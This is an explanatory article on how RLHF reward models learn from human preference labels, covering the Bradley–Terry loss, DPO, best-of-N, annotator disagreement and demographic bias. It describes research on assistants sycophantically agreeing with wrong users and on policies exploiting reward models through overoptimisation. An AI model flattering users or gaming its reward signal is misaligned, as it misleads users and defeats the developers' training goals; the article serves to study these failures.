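# How AI systems learn judgments of better and worse from human preferences, and how those judgments go wrong

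## What is a preference-learned judgment, and how is it trained?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems, mainly the language models behind chat assistants, on people's choices between outputs. Developers use it where they cannot write down what a good output is. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of two short poems about a goldfish. No program can settle which is better, but people can usually say which they like more. People also find it far easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. Developers therefore collect thousands of comparisons, train a model to predict them, and use the predictions to train the assistant.

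An evaluative judgment is a score or a choice that marks one answer as better than another. An annotator makes one by picking an answer. A reward model is a language model altered to output a single number for a prompt and an answer, and it produces a judgment whenever it scores two answers to the same prompt. A judgment is preference-learned if it comes from training on people's choices rather than from a written rule. It may be wrong, and the people whose choices were used in training may not have had good reasons for them.

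### One comparison, from annotator to assistant

The standard method goes back to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. It then trained GPT-3, which only continued text, to imitate those answers. The resulting model responded to questions, and it produced most of the responses used for comparison.

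Suppose a user asks why bread dough rises, and the model writes two answers. Answer A explains in three sentences that yeast gives off carbon dioxide and the dough traps it. Answer B is a page long and names the wrong gas. An annotator reads both and picks A. The prompt, the two answers and a label for the winner make up a preference pair.

The label doesn't include the reason for the choice or show that A is correct. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. Some developers ask annotators how strongly they prefer the winner, for instance on an eight-point scale, but most reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. To collect more comparisons per sitting, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs.

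Developers then use the pair to train the reward model. They build this model by taking the fine-tuned language model and replacing its final layer, which turns its internal state into probabilities for the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. Early in training, the reward model might give A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.9, although A should score higher. Training adjusts the model's weights so that A's score rises relative to B's. After training on all the pairs (drawn from 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT), the reward model can score answers that no annotator has seen.

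In the last stage, the policy, which is the model that writes answers and will become the assistant, receives a new prompt, such as "Why do cakes sink in the middle?" It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes that answer a little more probable if the score was good and a little less probable if it was poor. Nobody reads the answer, and the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used at this stage had no human labels. The annotator's choice about bread still affects the outcome, because the reward model learned to associate certain features of the text with winning. Those features might be accuracy, brevity or the absence of bullet points, any of which would explain the annotator's choice.

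The method worked well enough to change how the industry trains models. OpenAI's annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and they also preferred those of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Developers have since added many rounds of training and other kinds of reward, such as programs that check mathematical answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mixture of reward signals for ChatGPT, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. A preference-learned score is only one of the signals added together in such a mixture, and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

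### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the chance that an annotator prefers A to B depend only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The score difference is the natural logarithm of the odds that the annotator picks A. A difference of 1 means odds of e (about 2.718) to 1, or a 73% chance that the annotator picks A.

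The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

| Score of chosen answer minus score of rejected answer | Predicted chance of the annotator's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

Training pushes on the two scores with a strength equal to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. With the bread answers at 0.2 and 0.9, that probability is 67%, so the pair changes the model a good deal. Once A's score is 2 higher than B's, the probability is 12%, and the pair changes the model very little.

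*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on image generation that covers the same method, shows that minimising this loss brings the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the rates at which people chose each answer. If 73 annotators in 100 pick A, the best-fitting score difference is 1. A gap in score therefore measures how reliably people choose one answer over another, not how much better it is. A small improvement in layout that nine in ten annotators prefer produces a gap of 2.2. If two answers are otherwise equally good but one contains a dangerous error that no annotator notices, there is no gap. Meta tried to account for strength of preference when it trained Llama 2 by adding a margin to the loss for clear-cut pairs, but according to Lambert it dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

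The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both does not change the result. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that two reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A score of zero therefore has no special meaning, and a positive score does not indicate a good answer. If an answer about bread scores 3.1 and an answer about tax scores 1.2, this does not show that the bread answer is better, because no annotator compared the two and shifting all the scores for either prompt would not have changed the loss. Ouyang and colleagues chose the zero point so that answers written by their contractors scored zero on average.

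The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that each answer has one underlying strength. It therefore cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and it can represent a population split into groups with opposite tastes only as an average.

### Training the assistant on the score

A policy trained only to raise its score would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to rate highest, including text quite unlike anything the annotators judged. Developers hold it back with a penalty for moving away from the model it started from. For each prompt, they look for the policy that maximises

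expected reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ base model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Take the answers that the policy writes, work out for each how many times more probable it is under the policy than under the base model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. If the two models behave identically, the result is zero. It becomes large when the policy often writes things that the base model would almost never write. (The "base model" in this formula is usually the version that has already learned to imitate example answers, as it was for InstructGPT.)

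The number β is the optimisation pressure. The larger it is, the lighter the penalty and the further the policy can move from the base model to increase reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this form of the objective. Many other papers, including those on InstructGPT and DPO, use β for the inverse quantity, the weight of the penalty. A larger β in those papers means less pressure, and a β of 0.1 there corresponds to a β of 10 here.

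The objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the base model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by an exponential of the reward:

new probability = base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Z is the total over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base model writes only the two bread answers, A 30% of the time and B 70%, and A scores 1 point higher than B. With β = 1, the odds of A grow by a factor of 2.7, and the policy writes A 54% of the time. With β = 2 it writes A 76% of the time, and with β = 5 more than 98%. The reward model's scores are the same in all three cases, so the increase comes entirely from the stronger optimization pressure, β.

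The solution also depends heavily on the base model. Because the formula multiplies the base probability, an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. At β = 1, an answer that the base model writes once in a million tries must score about 14 points higher than a common one to become as likely. Real training only approximates this solution, because nobody can compute Z, which sums over every possible text. Developers instead use algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves the policy in small steps from sampled answers. Shapira and colleagues treat the formula as a description of what such algorithms approach if they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model.

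### Best-of-N, DPO and LLM judges

Best-of-N applies a reward model without training the policy. The developer draws N answers to a prompt from the base model, scores them and keeps the highest. N plays the role of β. With N = 4, the winner has a 34% chance of coming from the top tenth of the base model's answers, as ranked by the reward model, and with N = 16 the chance is 81%. Only the order of the scores matters, not the gaps between them. Researchers like the method because its effect is exact and easy to analyse. Some developers also fine-tune the model on the winning answers. Lambert calls this rejection sampling, though other writers use that name for best-of-N itself.

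Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution for the best policy to express the reward in terms of that policy. This implicit reward equals (1/β) × log(policy probability / base probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. In the bread example at β = 1, A went from 30% to 54% and B from 70% to 46%. The difference between the two log ratios is 1, which is the score difference that produced the change. DPO puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Lambert reports that DPO tends to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in comparisons, but developers use it widely because it is much simpler. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian,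 Thompson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to pairs of models from different companies, treating the log ratio of their probabilities as the reward that would turn one model into the other.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to compare or score answers. The prompt contains the user's question, the answers and instructions, often with a written list of criteria called a rubric. In one widely copied prompt, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the instructions are to give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie, and to disregard the order and length of the answers. Developers use LLM judges to evaluate assistants and to label preference pairs in place of people, which costs far less. The judgments still depend indirectly on human preferences, since the judge is usually an assistant that has itself gone through preference training.

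### Where a judgment can depart from the intended value

The labels may not reflect what the developer values. The developer wants accurate explanations, but the annotator may have picked the first bread answer only because it was short. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had not written most of the prompts and had to infer what the users wanted. They also told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when grading the finished models, which were the priorities the team cared about in the end. OpenAI found that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ordinary users can favour agreeable answers, which is one cause of sycophancy.

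Even when the labels are sound, the reward model may not capture them. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. At that rate, a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match individual labels between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on whether the disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated in a few contested pairs. The InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of labels from annotators whose labels they had trained on and 69.6% from other annotators. Those results are respectable, but the models may still have missed a good deal, and we cannot tell from an accuracy figure whether a model learned to favour accuracy or brevity from the pair about bread. Some of what a reward model favours also comes from its base model rather than the labels. Christian and colleagues started with different base models, trained reward models from them on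 identical data, and found lasting differences in the values that the scores favoured.

Finally, the policy may exploit the reward model. A reward model that slightly overrates brevity does little harm when it only ranks ordinary answers. Under optimisation pressure, however, the policy shifts towards the highest-scoring answers, including those the reward model overrates most. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait correlates positively with exp(β × reward) among the base model's answers. This holds for both good and bad traits. If the highest scores go to one-line answers that explain nothing, enough optimisation pressure will produce an assistant that writes them. Its score rises while the quality of its answers falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

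## What do human labels reward?

A preference label doesn't include the reason for the choice, so researchers look for patterns across thousands of labels to learn what annotators reward. These patterns differ a good deal between datasets, and this seems to be partly because developers collect the labels in different ways.

### Three ways of collecting labels

HH-RLHF ("HH" stands for "helpful and harmless") comes from the AI developer Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a language model, which offered two replies at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for help with questions, documents or plans, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior,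 such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply so that training could steer away from it. Anthropic let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit.

These workers wrote their own requests, but they did so as part of their job. Someone who asks for a holiday itinerary without planning a holiday won't find out that the museum closes on Mondays, so she can judge only how helpful the reply looks. The instructions given to workers also make a large difference. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one of the two tasks did much worse than chance on the other.

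Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website where anyone can try chatbots for free. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. It offers no grading rubric, because its designers thought it would be hard to get so many people to apply one consistently. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the total at over 3 million a year later.

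Arena voters often ask about something they actually want, so they may be better able than crowdworkers to tell whether an answer helped. But they have no duty to be careful, and nobody asks them to consider honesty or safety. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of rising standards among these voters, points out that blind voting prevents people from judging a model by its reputation. Voters can still choose whichever answer tells them what they want to hear.

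*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta. The researchers hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour. The annotators went through training and attention tests. For each prompt, they chose among four answers, and they explained 44% of their choices in writing. The first prompt was either assigned or their own, and they wrote the follow-up prompts themselves. Two thirds of the 233,319 comparisons are in languages other than English. HH-RLHF, by contrast, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, all in English.

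Trained annotators who must sometimes explain their judgments probably judge more deliberately than visitors to a website. When they are given a prompt to work from, they are also judging how an answer treats someone else's claim, whereas on Arena the answer agrees or disagrees with the voter.

The choice of answers matters too, because people can only choose among the answers they are shown. Developers usually sample several times from one model or from a few. Zhang and colleagues did this with 21 models and found that a set of four answers contained one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When they asked for four answers representing "diverse values" in a single request, this rose to 60%. Three of the four opening answers in Community Alignment were generated with a single request of this kind, and the fourth is a default answer from Meta's Llama model.

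The researchers then tested whether the difference affects training. They built preference data with each method, had an LLM judge always choose the answer closer to a given value, and trained models on the results. The models trained on ordinary samples expressed the value better than the original model only about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing. Those trained on deliberately varied answers did so around 70 to 90% of the time. The judge applied the same preference in both cases, but the ordinary answers differed too little to give it a meaningful choice.

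### Finding the features that annotators reward

Researchers can study labels by guessing what people like, such as length or politeness, and checking whether the labels favor it, but they will find only the preferences they thought to test. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that needs no such guesses.

They first convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract answer B's list from answer A's. The result captures how the two answers differ, but a person cannot read it. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that compresses its input into a short description and is trained to rebuild the input from that description. Here the description has 32 slots, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. With so few slots, the network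 rebuilds its input most accurately when each slot represents a common difference, such as one answer using emojis and the other not.

A language model next reads five pairs in which a slot is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers. To check the description, another language model applies it to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the model's ratings do not correlate with the slot's values. Only the last step, a regression, uses the human labels. It estimates how much an answer's chance of being chosen changes if it has the feature, holding the difference in length constant.

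The team ran this on seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. The findings are therefore mostly about advice, opinion and style, and provide little evidence of how much annotators reward accuracy.

A handful of features per pair predicts human preferences with about two thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. On AUC, a measure of prediction where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. In Community Alignment, at least one of the four active features also matched the annotator's written explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

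Across the datasets, people like direct answers that stay on topic and structured formatting. Headings, lists and bold type raise an answer's chance of winning on Arena by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers an answer's chance of winning by 48 percentage points.

Most other preferences are specific to one dataset, and several reverse between datasets. Movva and colleagues used an LLM judge to look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes help an answer on Arena and on the discussion site Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helps on Arena but has the largest negative effect of any feature compared in PRISM, an academic dataset of conversations about values. A critical stance that stresses harms helps on Reddit but hurts in Community Alignment.

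The conflict over refusals is the most worrying. On Arena, an answer that refuses a request loses 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. When the team read those pairs, they found models correctly refusing toxic requests and losing to answers that often contained unsafe content. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, an answer that complies with a violent or illegal request loses 14 points. Developers commonly pool such datasets and so train one reward model on contradictory labels.

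These effects are all correlations, so a feature can predict winning without being the reason for it, and a reward model may learn it anyway. In Community Alignment, for example, answers that emphasise sustainability lose 34 points. Three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism seems an unlikely cause. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that the answers had brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to score answers lower whenever they emphasise sustainability, even when someone asks how to cut a household's emissions.

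The team also tested how the votes on refusals affect a reward model. They trained a small reward model on Arena votes and tested it on the safety questions from the benchmark RewardBench 2. It chose correctly 8.9% of the time, when guessing would have scored 25%. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the rest of the benchmark. So the votes against refusals did shape the reward model's judgment, and a fairly small number of them caused much of its poor accuracy on safety.

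### The claim that labels teach flattery

Agreement is harder to study than refusals or jokes, because an assistant should agree with a user who is right. Ajeya Cotra and other AI safety researchers had suggested that flaws in human judgments cause sycophancy, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested the idea. It first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta regularly gave in to users. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the labels.

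GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression on those features predicted the annotators' choices 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also preferred truthful answers more often, other things being equal.

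The regression gives agreement a single weight, which averages over users who were right and users who were wrong. So annotators who rewarded agreement only with correct users could have produced the same result as annotators who liked flattery.

A second experiment compared convincing answers that agreed with a user's misconception to answers that corrected it, across 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored agreement higher in 45% of cases. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

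The crowdworkers seem to have erred because the agreeing answers were well argued, rather than because they enjoyed agreement. The researchers had made those answers as persuasive as they could, by generating 4,096 versions and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The workers could not look anything up, and they did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves. Their errors probably call for a different remedy than a taste for flattery would, such as giving annotators time and sources.

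Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling reduced two of the three forms that Sharma and colleagues measured. Reinforcement learning increased some forms, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

### A grader that checks whether the user is right

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) revisits the question with a grader that distinguishes warranted from unwarranted agreement. In one example, a user's landlord ignored black mould for six months while the user's daughter developed breathing problems. The user now plans to destroy the landlord's ratings from several fake accounts. It is appropriate to sympathise and to encourage the user to warn other tenants, but an answer that also endorses the fake accounts is sycophantic.

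The grader is an LLM judge that works in two stages. It first labels each claim the user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on religion or values, or unverifiable. It also records how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm a wrong response could do. It then rates the answer's agreeability on a seven-point scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). The steps in between include asking clarifying questions, staying neutral and leaving out a relevant concern. Fixed rules then combine the two stages, flagging an answer for inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correction and for inappropriate pushback if it strongly challenges a valid claim.

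The team checked these flags against human judgment twice. Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers, discussed the ones they disagreed on and settled their final labels. The grader matched the majority on 275 of them, or 92%. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement and the majority did not, so it flags somewhat too often. Five experienced annotators had labelled a further 99 examples, and the grader matched their agreed verdict 93% of the time.

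Those figures are good, but they apply to the yes-or-no flag. The main results depend on a finer judgment of which of two answers is more agreeable, and the grader is less reliable there. When the researchers repeated the grading with two other language models, any two of the three graders gave the same verdict (A, B or a tie) on only 54 to 61% of pairs. Random errors in these verdicts would tend to hide a real preference for agreement rather than create one. A bias shared by all three models would be more serious, and comparing their verdicts cannot rule it out.

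### What the labels contain

The researchers drew up to 50,000 examples from each of HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. That left 41,783 graded instances. They then calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often people preferred the less agreeable one. The table gives this margin in percentage points for all claims and for three kinds of claim. For Community Alignment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues split each choice among four answers into pairs.

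| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
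| Margin, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People slightly prefer more agreeable answers on average. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The two other graders found margins in the same direction, of 7 to 10 points for HH-RLHF and Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 points for Community Alignment.

Part of this apparent preference for agreement is a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected. On Arena, the preferred answer was 4.1 points less likely than the other answer to dispute a valid claim, but only 2.0 points more likely to agree inappropriately. The two differences were about equal in HH-RLHF, at 2.5 and 2.3 points, and both were under 1 point in Community Alignment.

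Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the labels do not support the claim that annotators generally reward flattery, since the preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This describes HH-RLHF quite well but not Arena, where the margin for invalid moral claims (+23.4) is larger than the margin for valid factual ones. A user making such a moral claim might be defending something like the fake-review campaign, and Arena voters clearly favoured the answers that agreed. In Community Alignment, the margin for invalid moral claims was −2.3, a slight preference for the less agreeable answer.

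The researchers suggest that the two datasets differ so much because an Arena voter picks the answer she personally likes, whereas a Community Alignment annotator may be thinking more explicitly about values. It may also matter that the Arena voter is deciding whether to reward an answer that contradicts her own claim. Consistent with this, the preference for agreeable answers was stronger across the datasets among users who seemed closed to disagreement. When Arena users made an invalid claim but signalled that they were open to criticism, the margin was −3.5.

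These results don't show that the protocol caused the differences, because the datasets differ in their prompts, models and annotators as well as their instructions, and no one has put the same pairs of answers through all three procedures. Language does not explain the small margin in Community Alignment, which was +0.7 in the English examples alone.

The results for particular kinds of claim also rest on far fewer comparisons than the totals. The study reports any category with more than 100 pairs, and with 100 pairs, chance alone could move a margin by about 13 points either way. Even in Community Alignment, annotators sometimes preferred flattery. Among its American annotators, preferred answers were more agreeable by 10.1 points on invalid factual claims and by 3.4 points on valid ones, though the first figure comes from only 375 pairs.

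### How warranted agreement could still teach flattery

Even when annotators mostly reward agreement for good reasons, their labels can mislead a reward model, which has to infer those reasons. Suppose each of 1,000 pairs contains one answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. In 900 pairs the user is right, and annotators choose the agreeing answer 65% of the time. In the other 100 the user is wrong, and they choose it only 40% of the time. These annotators are sensible, but the agreeing answer still wins in 625 of the 1,000 pairs.

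Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that could distinguish true claims from false ones would learn from these labels to score agreement 0.62 higher than disagreement when the user is right and 0.41 lower when the user is wrong. A reward model that cannot distinguish them can learn only the average, so it always scores agreement 0.51 higher, even when the user is wrong and the annotators favoured a correction. Training a policy against these scores can strengthen its tendency to agree.

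Real reward models presumably fall somewhere in between. They recognise many false claims and miss others, so their general tendency to reward agreement should show most where the truth is hard to recognise. The misconception experiment fits this account. The Claude 2 reward model came closest to preferring agreement over an explained correction on the misconceptions that Claude 2 itself had rated most likely to be true. This evidence is only suggestive, because the reward model had learned from AI judgments as well as human ones.

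If the account is right, developers would need to check the mix of examples as well as use careful annotators. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing preference data by whether the user's claims are valid, and giving more weight to cases where the user needs correcting. In the example above, adding several hundred more pairs with mistaken users would shrink the average reward for agreement, even if people judged the same way as before.

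How much sycophancy real labels produce in this way is still unknown. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed the labels but did not train models on them. They did train models in a separate experiment, but against written rubrics. Researchers could adapt the label-reversal test on refusals. They would find the pairs in which annotators rewarded agreement with a false claim, reverse or reweight them, retrain the reward model, and measure whether it still scores responses higher for agreeing with users who are wrong.

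## Whose preferences count when annotators disagree?

A reward model that cannot distinguish correct users from mistaken ones learns an average over both. It averages over annotators in the same way, because developers usually pool everyone's labels and leave out who gave each one. People with opposite tastes therefore shape a single score for each answer.

### A majority that loses

Suppose a user asks for a joke about a politician, and annotators compare three answers: a cutting joke (A), a mild joke (B) and a polite refusal (C). Fifty-five percent of the annotators rank A above B and B above C. The other 45% find the cutting joke offensive, so they rank B above C and C above A. The developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair.

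A majority of annotators (55%) prefer A to B, and the same percentage prefer A to C, but every annotator prefers B to C. B therefore has the highest average win rate against the other two, at 72.5%, compared with 55% for A and 22.5% for C.

The Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce all three results. If it scored A above B, it would predict that A beats C more often than B does, but B beats C every time and A beats C only 55% of the time. The loss is lowest when the model matches each answer's average win rate, which puts B 0.53 points above A and A 0.99 points above C.

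| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

Training a policy on these scores hides most of the disagreement from users. If the base model produces the three answers equally often, a policy trained with β = 5 produces B 93% of the time.

Including the refusal changes which answer wins, although nobody ranks the refusal first. If annotators had compared only A and B, A would have scored 0.20 higher. So the winner can depend on which answers a developer happens to include in the comparisons.

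B is a reasonable choice, since no annotator ranks it last, whereas 45% rank A last. A committee might well choose B as a compromise. But the developer in this example got B by using the standard loss, without ever weighing compromise against majority rule.

### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does, provided that the developer has plenty of data, compares all pairs equally often and uses a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. In the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. In the example above, with 100 annotators, the mild joke gets 145 points, the cutting joke 110 and the refusal 45. Dividing these totals by 200, the most any answer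 could get, gives the average win rates above.

The theorem applies to any "hidden context", which is Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes the annotator's identity and the instructions the annotator received. Pooling the two halves of HH-RLHF creates hidden context because some workers were judging helpfulness and others harm.

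Comparisons also leave out how much people care. The researchers imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions it less. This saves the majority a little reading, but poorer students may lose their chance of affording college.

When users disagree about an answer, no algorithm can reliably determine from comparisons alone whether the answer does more good than harm. Suppose half of users gain 3 units of benefit from an answer and the other half lose 1, so it does good on average. If half instead gained 1 and the other half lost 3, it would do harm on average. The labels would split evenly in both cases, so the developer couldn't use them to tell which case is real.

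The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% who like the cutting joke falsely ranked the mild joke below the refusal, B's average win rate would drop to 45% and A would come first.

Under other conditions, the results can be worse than those of the Borda count. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies reward models that score an answer only by a weighted sum of fixed features. Even when trained perfectly, such a model can score answer A above answer B when every annotator prefers B. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, since real reward models also adjust their features during training.

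### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should output a distribution over possible scores for each answer. One version outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. During training, the model predicts which of two answers an annotator will choose by calculating the probability that a score drawn at random from one answer's distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's. An answer that divides annotators should get a wide distribution.

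They tested this on HH-RLHF with reward models built from Llama 2. The prompts in that dataset largely indicate whether a worker was judging helpfulness or harm, so the researchers first had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers rather than from hidden context. With the bell-curve version, this share was 89% for helpfulness labels, 77% for harmlessness labels and 53% for the mixture. The lower share for the mixture shows that the method detected the conflict between the two criteria without information about which one each label used.

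A developer can use the distributions cautiously by ranking answers by the low end of their range. The team collected 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels ranked the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The ten-score version did so 32% of the time when answers were ranked by their average score, but only 13% when they were ranked by the bottom 1% of their range. The ten-score version's accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

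So the improvement came from the caution, and the distributions alone didn't help. The researchers tested only the reward models' choices and did not train an assistant on them. A wide distribution shows that people disagree about an answer, but not who holds which view. In the joke example, a cautious developer would still choose B, because many people strongly reject A.

### Which groups agree with reward models?

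If the annotators are unrepresentative, the resulting scores may suit some groups better than others. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with public opinion. The main test used 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups in the United States.

Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question, then converted the scores into percentages using the same exponential formula as the Bradley–Terry model. If "very likely" came out at 40%, Elle compared that with the share of each group that chose that answer. The measure of agreement depends on how far one set of percentages must shift along the answer scale to become the other. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

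The choice of reward model affected agreement more than the choice of group did. On a second dataset, PRISM, agreement with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the ranking of groups by agreement was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and they also matched people with incomes below $30,000 well. They matched people at the political extremes and some religious groups poorly.

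The method may explain part of this pattern. Suppose a reward model gives all four answers to a question the same score. Its agreement with a group evenly split across the four answers would be 1, while its agreement with a group that unanimously chose an answer at one end of the scale would be 0.5. Groups with strong, shared views will therefore tend to look badly represented whenever the scores are close together. The results show that these reward models fail to reproduce such groups' opinions, but they don't show that the models favour the opposite opinions.

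Elle also tried to steer the scores by describing a person from a target group in the prompt. The prompt gave a short biography, told the model to answer as a member of the group, or included a survey question about the person's background with its answer. The effects were statistically detectable but small (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched the target group better without steering. On a separate test of stereotypes, steering made two of five reward models more likely to favour the stereotyped text and one less likely. Elle ran most of these tests in 2024 on models that are now old, and newer ones may follow such prompts better.

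### African American English

Dialect is easier to test in a controlled way, because researchers can change the wording and keep the meaning. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models generally score replies in mainstream English above replies in African American English, even when the user writes in African American English. Training on these scores would push an assistant to answer those users in mainstream English.

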